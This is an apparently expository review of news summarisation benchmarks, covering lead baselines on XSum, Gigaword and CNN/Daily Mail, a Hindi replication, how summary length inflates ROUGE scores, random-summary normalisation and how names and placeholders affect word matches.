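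The comparison covers XSum and three older news datasets. The lead baseline copied the first three sentences of each article for CNN, the first four for the Daily Mail, the first 100 words for the New York Times and the first sentence for XSum. The best-sentences row gives the score from picking the article sentences that best match the reference, which is roughly the highest score that copying whole sentences could achieve.

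| | CNN | Daily Mail | New York Times | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead baseline, ROUGE-1 | 29.15 | 40.68 | 31.85 | 16.30 |
| Lead baseline, ROUGE-2 | 11.13 | 18.36 | 15.86 | 1.61 |
| Best sentences, ROUGE-1 | 50.38 | 55.12 | 52.08 | 29.79 |
| Reference words not in the article | 16.8% | 17.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |

On XSum, the first sentence of an article scores only about one point higher on ROUGE-1 than a sentence picked at random, which scores 15.16, and it scores slightly lower on ROUGE-2. Narayan and colleagues' network, which writes its own sentence, scores 31.89 on ROUGE-1.

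For example, one article's reference summary reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing "on a beach in Portugal". The first sentence left in the article begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach". It doesn't repeat what the incident was because the reader is expected to have just learned that. The two sentences share only "on", "beach" and "in". They have 15 and 21 words, so their ROUGE-1 is 6/36, or 0.17, which is close to the average for the whole set.

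The lead scores poorly on XSum partly because BBC reporters put the news in the first sentence, and Narayan and colleagues moved that sentence from the input to the reference. In Gigaword, by contrast, Rush and colleagues used the first sentence as the entire input. Position is not the only reason that copying does badly on XSum, since its references also contain more rewording and even the best single sentence scores only 29.79.

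### A replication in Hindi

The lead was still hard to beat in September 2026. The system that lost to Lead-3 in *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* was a rebuilt version of a summariser that Mohd, Jan and Shah had published in 2020. It gives each sentence a score for each of seven features and adds them up with equal weights. The features are:

- the sentence's length
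- its position in the article
- how many of its words are frequent in the article but rare elsewhere (a measure known as TF-IDF)
- its number of nouns and verbs
- its number of proper nouns
- its similarity in meaning to the rest of the article
- whether it contains a cue phrase

It also groups sentences by meaning and takes the best from each group in turn, until it has three sentences.

The researchers tested it on 200 Hindi articles from XL-Sum, which pairs each BBC article with one reference, and 200 from ILSUM 2.0, a set of news articles and summaries. They checked their ROUGE software against the XL-Sum creators' version and found no difference on real summaries. The scores below are ROUGE-1 F1.

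| Method | XL-Sum | ILSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| First sentence only | – | 44.1 |
| Seven features, equal weights | 18.6 | 25.6 |
| Position alone | 22.8 | – |
| Six features, without position | 18.2 | – |
| TextRank | 20.4 | 26.8 |
| Three random sentences | 20.0 | 23.3 |

On XL-Sum, the seven-feature system scored lower than three random sentences. On ILSUM, it beat random selection by only about two points. TextRank, which doesn't use the seven features, also scored lower than Lead-3 on both datasets, so a mistake in the rebuilt system probably doesn't explain the low scores.

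Scoring sentences by position alone reproduces Lead-3 exactly, because the position score falls with each sentence and the first three always score highest. Adding the six other features made the system worse. The researchers then tried increasing the weight on position. In a simpler version that used only position and TF-IDF, ROUGE-1 on the ILSUM validation articles rose from 34.7 at equal weights to 56.0 when position had 16 times the weight of TF-IDF. On new test articles, this best setting tied Lead-3 on XL-Sum, at 23.1 each, and fell just short on ILSUM, at 51.6 to 52.2. A tie is about what one would expect, because with so much weight on position the system was picking nearly the same sentences as Lead-3.

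One XL-Sum article, a 17-sentence report on a cricket match between India and Bangladesh, shows which sentences score highly on the other features. The reference summary says that the second Test begins on Friday in Chittagong and that India, having won the first, will try to take the series 2–0. Lead-3 returns the three opening sentences, which introduce the match. The version without position picks three sentences from the last fifth of the report, and two of them are the squad lists. These lists score highly on several features meant to detect importance because they are long and full of proper nouns that are rare in other articles, but they share almost no words with the summary.

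XL-Sum and ILSUM differ mainly in how much their references copy from the opening. Random sentences score about the same on both, 20.0 and 23.3. Lead-3 scores about 3 points higher than random sentences on XL-Sum and 29 points higher on ILSUM. Its ROUGE-2 on ILSUM is 45.1, against 17.70 on CNN/Daily Mail, which is possible only if the ILSUM references repeat long stretches of the opening nearly word for word. The researchers describe an ILSUM reference as effectively a lightly edited copy of the article's first sentences. Including important information from further down the article would therefore lower a system's score.

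They limit their conclusion to these two collections and to three-sentence summaries, and do not rule out that the seven features would help where reference summaries draw on the whole article. To test this, they propose a new Hindi collection for which people would write longer summaries using material from throughout each article, preferably with several summaries per article.

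## How the length of a summary moves its ROUGE score

The layout of news explains why the opening of a sentence matches a headline well, but not why the whole sentence does. Copying the whole sentence involves no choice of words, yet it had a ROUGE-1 score of 28.91 on Fevry and Phang's pairs, the highest of any method there that had not trained on headlines. That result depends on how the scoring formula treats length, and copying everything scores differently under the three measures researchers have used, which are recall with a length limit, recall without one, and F1.

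### Recall, with and without a limit

Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall only. For ROUGE-L he used an F-measure with a weight, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

When β is 1, the F-measure is F1. As β grows, the terms containing β² dominate, precision cancels out, and F approaches recall. Lin set β so high for the DUC contests that only recall counted.

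Recall divides the matches by the length of the reference, so words that match nothing don't lower it. The container-ship sentence shares five words with its seven-word headline, so copying all 26 of its words gives a recall of 5/7, or 0.71, against 0.43 for the first eight. A compression system only deletes words, which can't add a match, so without a length limit it can't beat the whole sentence on ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L recall. The same limit applies to the ROUGE-1 recall of any extractive system that uses each input word at most once.

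ROUGE-2 is an exception, because deleting the words between two others can bring them together as a pair. Rush and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a joint venture in Siberia whose headline is "gazprom chevron set up joint venture". The sentence contains all six headline words in order, with other words in between. It matches only two of the headline's five word pairs, "set up" and "joint venture", for a recall of 0.40. If every other word were deleted, it would match all five.

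*A Large-Scale Multi-Length Headline Corpus* (Hitomi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2019) measured how far headline writers reuse words by scoring complete Gigaword inputs against their headlines. ROUGE-1 recall was 62.03 and precision was 17.74. The best system of Rush and colleagues had a recall of 31.00 on its own test pairs, so a program that copied its whole input would have scored about twice as high on recall with no length limit.

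NIST's 75-byte limit removes this loophole by cutting a copy of the whole sentence to its first 75 bytes, which is the prefix baseline. For the container-ship sentence, both score 0.43.

The 75-byte limit makes extra length harmless but puts short summaries at a disadvantage. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) trained networks whose headlines averaged about eight words on Gigaword, while 75 bytes hold about 13. For DUC-2004 they therefore forced the networks to write exactly 30 words every time. The scoring software cut off more than half of each output, but every summary filled the limit.

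On Gigaword, Rush and colleagues also applied the 75-character cut, but they tuned their systems to the average headline length. The prefix baseline therefore had about 13 words, while the systems had about eight. Since extra words can raise recall but not lower it, the 7.86-point lead of ABS+ over the prefix probably understates the difference between them.

### The change to F1

Two groups switched to F1 for scoring Gigaword summaries in 2016. Chopra and colleagues called it "more balanced" than recall and used it to rescore Rush and colleagues' systems, though they kept recall for DUC-2004. Nallapati and colleagues argued that recall with a length limit makes results hard to compare, because the score depends on the limit and the limit varies between test sets. Recall without a limit, they added, favours longer summaries, whereas F1 can penalise a long summary without a fixed length.

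Nallapati and colleagues also used full-length F1 on CNN/Daily Mail, and others followed. *SummaRuNNer* (2016), a paper on a network that selects whole sentences, reports that always outputting three sentences gave high recall but reduced precision. It suggests that varying the number of sentences might raise F1.

Most researchers used to compare summaries of equal length. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) looked up the most cited summarisation papers from 2000 to 2015 and found that all of them did so. They report that after 2016, papers on neural summarisation adopted F1 without further discussion, and that systems with outputs of quite different lengths appeared in the same tables.

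### When one more word raises F1

F1 does penalise length, but only when the extra words match too seldom. The formula shows how seldom.

Take a summary of c words with m matches, scored against a reference of r words, so that F1 = 2m / (c + r). Add one word that has a probability p of matching. The summary now has c + 1 words and, on average, m + p matches:

expected F1 = 2(m + p) / (c + r + 1)

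Subtracting the old score from the new one gives the expected change:

change = (2p − F1) / (c + r + 1)

Adding a word raises the expected F1 score whenever p, its probability of matching the reference, is greater than F1/2. At a score of 0.25, which is typical of lead baselines on Gigaword, p has to be greater than one in eight.

Adding a word can be worthwhile even if it probably won't match, because a match raises F1 far more than a miss lowers it. Suppose an eight-word summary has two matches with an eight-word headline, so F1 is 4/16, or 0.25. A ninth word that matches raises F1 to 6/17, or 0.353, and one that doesn't lowers it to 4/17, or 0.235, so the gain is seven times the loss.

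Adding a word to a summary raises its expected recall if the word has any chance of matching the reference. To raise expected precision, the word must be more likely to match than the words already in the summary are on average. To raise expected F1, its chance of matching must exceed half the current F1, a threshold that is never above one half because F1 cannot exceed 1. The same rule applies to ROUGE-2, except that the new word and the one before it must match as a pair. A lead scores about 0.08 on ROUGE-2 on Gigaword, so a chance of just over 1 in 25 is enough there.

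### Two sentences at different lengths

In the container-ship sentence, matches come in two groups, and the score rises and falls accordingly.

| Words copied | Last word copied | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | at | 3 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 12 | the | 3 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 14 | port | 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 18 | early | 5 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 26 (all) | casualties | 5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

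The words "the entrance to the" match nothing and lower the score by 0.08 in total. "French" and "port" then raise it by more than that. After "port" there is nothing left to match, so every further word lowers the score. An 18-word copy that ends at "early" still scores 0.40, the same as the eight-word copy. Copying the whole sentence scores 0.10 lower.

For this sentence, stopping early scores higher than copying everything, but the reverse is true for the sentence about New Zealand's "gutsy" outgoing prime minister. Its first eight words score 0.11, while all 28 words score 8/39, or 0.21, because the full copy includes "clark", "gutsy" and the possessive ending, which are also in the headline.

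Averaged over the two sentences, the eight-word copy and the full copy both score 0.25. The short copy scores well when the headline's words come early in the sentence and badly otherwise. The full copy never scores very well, but it always includes every word that the sentence and headline share. A benchmark score is an average over thousands of such sentences, so the two methods can end up with similar scores.

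### Why copying everything is a good guess

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a general version of the F1/2 rule. It covers programs that decide which items in a list deserve a label, for example which of 26,853 subject terms belong to a medical article. A program with accurate probabilities gets the highest F1 by labelling every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. Choosing which words of a sentence to keep is the same kind of problem.

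The threshold for assigning a label therefore depends on how good the program is. In one of their examples, an item with a probability of 0.1 gets the label if it is the likeliest in its group. In a large group where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about two-thirds, so the threshold is about one-third and the same item doesn't get the label. For summaries, this means that the less accurately a system can predict the headline's words, the longer its best-scoring output is.

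Lipton and colleagues also showed that when every item looks equally likely, the best policy is to label everything, however rare the true cases are. If each word in a sentence has the same chance p of matching, a summary of c words has about pc matches, and the bar a new word must clear is pc / (c + r). That is always smaller than p, so the next word is always worth adding, up to the end of the sentence. The full-text baseline applies this policy to headlines. Lipton and colleagues call labelling everything undesirable, because a program with no useful information then applies rare labels everywhere.

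In the Gigaword training pairs, according to averages published by Rush and colleagues, a sentence of 31.3 words shares 4.6 words with a headline of 8.3, so an average word has about a 15 per cent chance of matching. Eight words picked at random would have a ROUGE-1 F1 of about 0.14, and the whole sentence would score 9.2/39.6, or 0.23. The first 75 characters, about 13 words, contain 2.6 of the shared words and would score 5.2/21.3, or 0.24. Adding words to that opening raises F1 only if more than 12 per cent of them match, which is half the current score. About 11 per cent of the remaining 18 words match, so adding all of them hardly changes the score. These scores are approximate because they are ratios of averages.

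Hitomi and colleagues report a precision of 17.74 and a recall of 62.03 on different pairs. These combine to an F1 of 27.6, close to Fevry and Phang's 28.91.

Copying the whole input scores well only when the input is not much longer than the reference. Hitomi and colleagues made the same measurement on Japanese news, using the first three sentences of each article as the input. Each article had several headlines, written by professional editors for different screens. Against headlines of up to 26 characters, the three sentences had a precision of 13.26 and a recall of 77.38, giving an F1 of about 22.6. Against headlines of up to ten characters, recall rose to 85.02 but precision fell to 5.42, giving an F1 of about 10.2. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average article has 781 tokens and the average reference has 56. Even if an article of that length contained every word of its reference, the full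 text could have an F1 of no more than 112/837, or 0.13.

### Lead scores at different lengths on Gigaword

Schumann and colleagues measured the effect on the standard Gigaword test set. They scored copies of the first n words and of the first p per cent of each sentence, for many values of n and p. ROUGE-1 F1 was highest when they copied about 18 words or about half the sentence. The 18-word copy scored about 25.6, which is 4.2 points more than the usual eight-word baseline.

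An 18-word copy is more than twice as long as the average headline and usually breaks off mid-clause, so nobody would call it a better headline than the eight-word copy. Its score rises because an added word increases F1 whenever its chance of matching exceeds half the current F1. Going from eight words to ten raises the score from 21.39 to 23.03, which implies that each added word matched roughly 18 per cent of the time, when about 11 per cent was enough to raise the score.

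This matters when comparing systems because their outputs differ in length. Schumann and colleagues collected unsupervised systems whose summaries averaged between 9 and 15 words, all of which earlier papers had compared with a copy of the first eight words. They sorted the systems into three groups by length and compared each group with a lead baseline of matching length.

They also entered their own system, which can write summaries of any length. It starts with the required number of words, picked at random from the sentence and kept in their original order. At each step it swaps one chosen word for one it had left out, and keeps the swap if the result scores at least as well on a formula that multiplies fluency by closeness in meaning to the sentence. It repeats the search from several random starting points and returns the best result. One version learned fluency from news sentences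 and the other from headlines, and neither was trained on sentences paired with their headlines.

| Output length | Copy of the opening | Own system, trained on sentences | Own system, trained on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 21.39 | 23.09 | 26.32 |
| 10 words | 23.03 | 24.44 | 27.52 |
| Half the sentence | 24.97 | 25.58 | 27.05 |

Fevry and Phang's network and SEQ3 both write summaries half as long as the sentence. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores are 1.77 and 3.31 points higher than the eight-word copy's but lower than the half-sentence copy's, so length accounts for all of the apparent gain.

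Schumann and colleagues' system is the only unsupervised one in their comparison that beats copying half the sentence. When trained without headlines, it scores 0.61 points higher than the copy on ROUGE-1 and 0.23 higher on ROUGE-L, but lower on ROUGE-2 (8.44 against 8.65). Its lead over copying is larger for short outputs, at 1.70 points for eight words. This is expected, because the outputs of extractive methods become more alike as they keep more of the sentence, and are identical at full length.

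The version trained on headlines scores highest at ten words and slightly lower at half the sentence, while plain copying is still improving at that length. This also fits the F1/2 rule. A system that picks words well has a higher score, so extra words must meet a higher threshold to raise it, and they stop helping at a shorter length.

Grouping by length still leaves some differences in length within each group. In the ten-word group, Wang and Lee's outputs average 10.8 words and Zhou and Rush's average 9.3. Between eight and ten words, each extra word adds almost 0.9 points to a plain copy's score, so a difference of 1.5 words could add about 1.3 points. Wang and Lee's system leads by 0.81 on ROUGE-1, which length alone could explain.

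Length also affects the highest score an extractive system could reach. Schumann and colleagues put this ceiling at 45 ROUGE-1 points, because 45 per cent of the words in the test headlines also occur in the sentence. Their calculation assumes a summary as long as the headline, in which the other 55 per cent of the words match nothing. A system that could identify the shared words would score higher by returning only those. Its recall would still be 0.45, but its precision would be 1, and F1 would be 0.9/1.45, or 0.62. Longer outputs therefore help only systems that can't tell which words will match. For the container-ship sentence, the five words "container ship aground french port" score 10/12, or 0.83.

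The 75-byte cut on DUC-2004 already equalises length, so Schumann and colleagues set their system to 13 words. The version trained on sentences scored 24.21, against 22.50 for copying the first 75 characters. Its lead of 1.71 is almost the same as its lead at eight words on Gigaword.

### Score curves on CNN/Daily Mail

Sun and colleagues found the same rise and fall on longer summaries. They ran four systems on the CNN/Daily Mail test set and varied the length of the output:

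- Lead, which copies full sentences from the start of the article
- Random, which picks full sentences at random without repeating any
- TextRank, which picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article
- See and colleagues' pointer-generator, which they forced to write more or less by setting a minimum and a maximum length

The first three systems wrote summaries of 50 to 300 words, but the pointer-generator went only up to about 150 because longer summaries took too much computation. For all four, recall rose steadily with length and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly. No system scored better past 100 words than it had with shorter summaries. Below 100 words the four curves overlapped and crossed, so a system could pass another by writing longer summaries.

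The random curve also turns down, although Lipton and colleagues' result suggests that random selection should improve all the way to the full text. Repeated words probably explain the difference. ROUGE counts a word only as often as it occurs in the reference, so if the reference contains "the" three or four times, any further "the" in the summary doesn't match. A long extract from an article has many more repeats than a single sentence, so the chance that the next word will match keeps falling.

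Length also affects scores that compare meaning instead of counting shared words. Sun and colleagues used five methods to turn the lead summaries and the references into lists of numbers that encode meaning, then measured how similar they were. Similarity rose as the lead summaries grew to about 100 words, then levelled off or dropped slightly.

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, separated the effect of length from the effect of content. They took summaries that three neural models had written for three datasets and shuffled them, so that each reference was compared with a summary of a different text. They then estimated how the score changes when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.72 points with the matching summaries and by 0.46 with the shuffled ones, so much of the gain did not depend on the summary's content. ROUGE-2 rose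 by 0.39 points with the matching summaries and by only 0.03 with the shuffled ones. Long texts on different subjects share many single words but few word pairs. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning, fell slightly as the shuffled summaries got longer.

### A random summariser as a yardstick

To compare systems whose summaries differ in length, Sun and colleagues divided each system's ROUGE-1 F1 by the F1 of the random system at the same average length. They ran the random system ten times, averaged the scores, and interpolated between the two nearest lengths. A result of 1.35 means the system scores 35 per cent higher than random sentences of the same length. They decided against dividing by length because F1 does not rise in proportion to it, and against penalising summaries for being longer or shorter than the reference because that would assume the reference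 has the ideal length.

They rescored 16 systems, whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the random system's score rose from 24.5 to 29.6 through length alone. The table below lists ten of the systems, and the other six are variants of See and colleagues' network.

| System | Average length | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random system, same length | Ratio | Rank by F1 | Rank by ratio |
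|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 1.517 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 41.0 | 26.6 | 1.541 | 2 | 1 |
| Latent sentence selection | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |
| Pointer-generator with repetition control | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.403 | 5 | 5 |
| Lead-3, compressed | 61 | 38.3 | 27.9 | 1.369 | 6 | 9 |
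| Lead-3, compressed further | 56 | 37.7 | 27.3 | 1.381 | 9 | 7 |
| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 1.259 | 12 | 15 |
| Latent selection with compression | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.473 | 14 | 3 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.331 | 15 | 13 |

Lead-3, which produced the longest summaries, drops from fourth place to eleventh when scores are measured relative to random sentences. It also falls below the pointer-generator, which See and colleagues had found to score slightly lower than Lead-3. The pointer-generator's summaries were 23 words shorter on average, and its relative score is 1.403, against 1.351 for Lead-3.

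The system that rises most first selects sentences and then compresses them. Compression lowers its F1 from 40.9 to 36.2, but by the ratio the compressed version ranks third of the 16, ahead of the uncompressed one. Shortening a system's output doesn't always raise the ratio, though. Sun and colleagues also compressed the Lead-3 text, using a pointer-generator they had trained for the purpose on 1.16 million sentence pairs, and the ratio hardly changed.

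Some conclusions hold under either measure. Both versions of the bottom-up system, which restricts the words its network may copy from the article, stay in the top two places. The latent selection system beats Lead-3 on both measures with summaries of nearly the same length, so its advantage doesn't come from length.

### Limits of the yardstick

Dividing a summary's score by that of a random summary of the same length favours short summaries. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short summary can more easily beat an equally short random one by a large percentage. TextRank's 50-word summaries score 33 per cent above random, but its 70-word summaries score only 26 per cent above. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since TextRank takes its best sentences first. But any extractive system's ratio will approach 1 as its output approaches the full article.

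Lead-3's new rank is also less certain than its fall of seven places suggests. The systems ranked seventh to eleventh have ratios between 1.381 and 1.351, so small changes can reorder them. When Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis with a random system that cuts off its last sentence to reach an exact length, Lead-3 came tenth, 0.005 behind the system in seventh place. Subtracting the random score instead of dividing by it would put Lead-3 seventh, 10.5 points above random. The compressing system is third under all three calculations, so its rise is more reliable than Lead-3's fall.

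The random system also can't be applied directly to headlines, because it selects whole sentences and a Gigaword input has only one. Schumann and colleagues' baseline, which copies the opening words to an equal length, serves the same purpose there. It is harder to beat, because the opening of a news sentence matches a headline better than random words do.

Guo and Vosoughi tested whether the ratio brings scores closer to human opinion. They ranked 14 systems by each of 14 automatic measures, before and after dividing by the random system's score. They then compared each ranking with one based on human ratings of coherence, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement improved for seven measures, stayed the same for two and got worse for five. For ROUGE-1, which Sun and colleagues used for their ratios, τ fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

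That is weak evidence against the method. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs to order, so a fall of 0.11 means that about five more pairs came out in the wrong order. Coherence also depends mainly on how well the sentences fit together, which has little to do with how much of the reference a summary covers. Ratings of content would not easily settle the question either, because people also tend to rate longer summaries as more informative. Guo and Vosoughi's own correction, which estimates what each summary would have scored at the length of its reference, raised agreement for most measures but lowered it for ROUGE-1, from 0.36 to 0.30.

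## Names, numbers and fixed terms that headlines seldom reword

A copied word scores only if the headline writer used the same word. Fevry and Phang suggest that both copying baselines do well because news contains "specific terms that are rarely rephrased". They did not test this explanation or list the terms, but names are the obvious candidates, followed by numbers and set phrases such as "container ship".

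### Why a name is a safe word to copy

A headline writer can choose among many verbs for the same event but has few ways to refer to a person or a company. In one of Fevry and Phang's sample pairs, the truck maker Volvo "reported" a quarterly loss as sales "plunged". The headline, "volvo posts $ ### million loss on falling sales", replaces both verbs but keeps the name.

A three-word name that appears in both texts also gives three single-word matches and two word-pair matches. If an eight-word copy and an eight-word headline share such a name and nothing else, ROUGE-1 is 6/16, or 0.38, and ROUGE-2 is 4/14, or 0.29. Copying the first eight words averages a ROUGE-1 of 0.21 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.07 on the standard Gigaword pairs. Three shared words scattered through the text would give the same ROUGE-1 as the name but a ROUGE-2 of zero.

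Ten Gigaword sentences are printed with their headlines across papers by Fevry and Phang; Schumann and colleagues; and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (*Sequential Copying Networks*, 2018). The table shows how many words in those headlines also occur in the matching sentence, with nationalities counted as names.

| Type of word | In the ten headlines | Also in the sentence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 20 | 17 | 85% |
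| Verbs | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| All other words | 46 | 32 | 70% |

None of the three headline names missing from the sentences has a synonym there. One headline has "romania" where the sentence has "romanian", one has "spanish" where the sentence gives no country, and one has "myanmars" without its apostrophe. The two matching verbs are "turned" and "beat", and "beat" is the same in the past and present tenses. Stemming would match four more, such as "explode" with "exploded". The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate what their systems wrote, and ten pairs are too few to give reliable percentages. The pattern still fits Fevry and Phang's explanation.

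Names account for only 17 of the 51 matches in these pairs. In the container-ship pair, "french" is the only name among the five matches. Ordinary nouns for concrete things, such as "ship" and "port", also have few substitutes.

One of the ten headlines, "david ortiz helps red sox beat blue jays 10-9", is mostly names. The source sentence contains every word of it except "helps", but puts the two teams near the end. The source's first eight words match only "david ortiz", for a ROUGE-1 of 4/17, or 0.24. The whole 32-word sentence scores 16/41, or 0.39.

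### When a name costs points

In another of the ten pairs, from Schumann and colleagues, the headline is "castro meets chinese official". The sentence begins "fidel castro , cuba 's president of the council of state" and later reports that he "met with a chinese delegation here tuesday". Only "castro" and "chinese" match. "Met" does not match "meets", even with stemming, nor does "delegation" match "official".

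| Text scored | Words | Matches | Precision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 17 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| First eight words | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Sentence without "fidel" and the title | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Schumann and colleagues' eight-word output | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A reporter gives a person's full name and position at first mention, while a headline writer often uses only the surname. Here the first name and title take up nine of the sentence's 17 words, and none of them appear in the headline, so leaving them out doubles precision. ROUGE-2 is zero for all four texts because the headline contains only one word of the two-word name.

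Schumann and colleagues' output "fidel castro 's president met with chinese delegation" wrongly gives Castro a president, but it scores the same as the accurate shortened sentence. ROUGE-1 counts the two names whether or not the statement about them is correct.

Choosing sentences because they are full of names doesn't help either. That is why the Hindi system picked squad lists from a cricket report. Marek, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on about a million Czech articles in *Text Summarization of Czech News Articles Using Named Entities*. One of their methods uses the sentence with the highest share of name words as the headline. They also devised a version of ROUGE that compares only the names in the two texts. The scores below are F1.

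| Method | ROUGE-1 | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Random sentence | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Sentence with the highest share of names | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| Neural network with names labelled in its input | 14.7 | 5.0 |

Choosing the sentence with the most names matched no more of the headline's names than choosing a sentence at random. For a headline about retail trade growing in August, this method chose a sentence about Eurostat and the European Union. Labelling the names for the neural network did not help it match more of them either.

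Several features of the test lower the first sentence's score of 2.4, which otherwise seems to contradict the idea that copying gets the names right. About 36 per cent of the test headlines contain no name and score zero, so no method could score above about 64. The measure also requires exact matches, but Czech names change their endings with their grammatical role. Marek and colleagues used only each article's text, which the data set stores separately from the abstract. The text's first sentence often assumes that the reader knows the news, as in XSum. The Czech result is therefore weak evidence about Gigaword, where the input is the sentence that reports the news.

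### Replacing each name with one placeholder

The closest thing to an experiment on names uses two versions of the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. One has the original text. In the other, a program has replaced every name with an identifier, so "The United Nations" might become the single token "entity5" throughout an article and its summary. See and colleagues scored Lead-3 on the original text and compared the result with the score that the SummaRuNNer paper had reported for the other version.

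| Lead-3 on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Text with one identifier per name | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

See and colleagues suggest that names of several words may raise the overlap in the original text. If a summary and a reference of ten words each share a three-word name and two other separate words, ROUGE-1 is 10/20, or 0.50, and ROUGE-2 is 4/18, or 0.22. If the name is reduced to one token, each text has eight tokens, three of which match, so ROUGE-1 falls to 6/16, or 0.38, and ROUGE-2 falls to zero. ROUGE-2 should therefore fall more than ROUGE-1, and for lead-3 it does, by 11 per cent compared with 3 per cent.

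This comparison measures only the extra credit that a name earns by having several words. Names could contribute far more than one or two points in total, because an identifier in the summary still matches the same identifier in the reference. The two scores also come from different research groups, which may have prepared the text or set up the scoring differently. The identifiers could even create matches. If the program gives "Muhammadu Buhari" and "Buhari" the same identifier, a full name in the article matches a surname in the summary exactly. A cleaner test would keep the original text and ignore every match on a name.

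### Digits and rare words in Gigaword

In preprocessing, Rush and colleagues replaced every digit with # and the rarest words with one shared placeholder. This affects numbers and names most, because many rare words are names. Fevry and Phang warn that the handling of such special tokens can distort ROUGE.

The # signs can create false matches because they make all three-digit numbers identical. One of Fevry and Phang's sample headlines is "nearly ### people still hospitalized more than ### in critical condition". The 25-word source sentence also contains "nearly ###" and "more than ###". Copying the whole sentence gives seven exact matches and a ROUGE-1 of 14/36, or 0.39. If the original numbers in the headline differed from those in the sentence, a fair count would be five matches, for a score of 0.28. Some ROUGE software discards symbols such as # before counting, which removes the numbers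 from both texts and gives a score of 10/32, or 0.31.

The placeholder for rare words creates false matches in the same way. If the sentence names an obscure minister and the headline names an obscure town, both become the same token and match. The placeholder can also hide a real match. A system that reads the original text and correctly returns the minister's name gets no credit for it if the reference has only the placeholder. A system that is not allowed to output the placeholder, because readers don't want one in a headline, loses those matches too.

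Zhou and colleagues argue that a system gains little by copying rare words on the processed test sets, because the references no longer contain them. They drew a new test set from Gigaword and left its words and numbers untouched. They compared three neural networks on this set and on an older, processed one. One network had no copying component, one could copy a single word at a time from the input, and their own could copy a run of words in one step.

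| Network | ROUGE-1, processed | ROUGE-1, untouched | ROUGE-2, processed | ROUGE-2, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying component | 47.08 | 46.54 | 25.11 | 24.18 |
| Copies single words | 47.05 | 46.52 | 24.82 | 24.41 |
| Copies runs of words | 47.27 | 47.13 | 25.07 | 24.93 |

The processed and untouched sets contain different pairs, so only the gaps between networks can be compared across them. Copying runs of words raised ROUGE-1 by 0.19 points on the processed set and 0.59 on the untouched set. It lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.04 points on the processed set and raised it by 0.75 on the untouched set. Copying single words did not raise ROUGE-1 on either set.

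These gains are in the direction Zhou and colleagues predicted, but they are small. One likely reason is that the network without a copying component could still copy. When a network produced the unknown-word placeholder, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with the input word that the network weighted most heavily at that step. They describe this as a general step and do not exempt the network without a copying component.

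Zhou and colleagues found that about 58 per cent of the words in the training headlines are copied from the sentence, close to the 55 per cent implied by Rush and colleagues' averages. About 28 per cent are copied in runs of two or more words. These runs matter for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, and in Zhou and colleagues' examples they are often names, such as "red sox" and "blue jays".

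### What copying mechanisms add

A neural network without a copying mechanism can output only words from a fixed vocabulary, and news keeps introducing names that are not in it. In See and colleagues' tests, a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 words wrote two unknown-word placeholders where the article had "muhammadu buhari", the name of Nigeria's new president. Tripling the vocabulary lowered ROUGE-1 from 31.33 to 30.49.

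Their pointer-generator gets round this by calculating, at each step, a probability, p, of generating a word from the vocabulary rather than copying one from the article. The probability of outputting the word w is then

P(w) = p × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) × A(w)

Here P_vocab(w) is the probability that the vocabulary part of the network gives to w. The network's attention is a set of weights over the words of the article, and A(w) is the share of it that falls on occurrences of w. For "buhari" the first term is zero, but the second can still be large. This addition uses 1,153 extra parameters in a network of about 21.5 million. It raised ROUGE-1 from 31.33 to 36.44 and ROUGE-2 from 11.81 to 15.66.

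Names explain part of that gain, but the mechanism can copy any word. See and colleagues found that copying also stopped the network from replacing uncommon words with more common ones, such as "thwart" with "destabilize". Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gulcehre and colleagues, in which a mechanism that copied any unknown word did better on sentence summarisation than one that copied only names.

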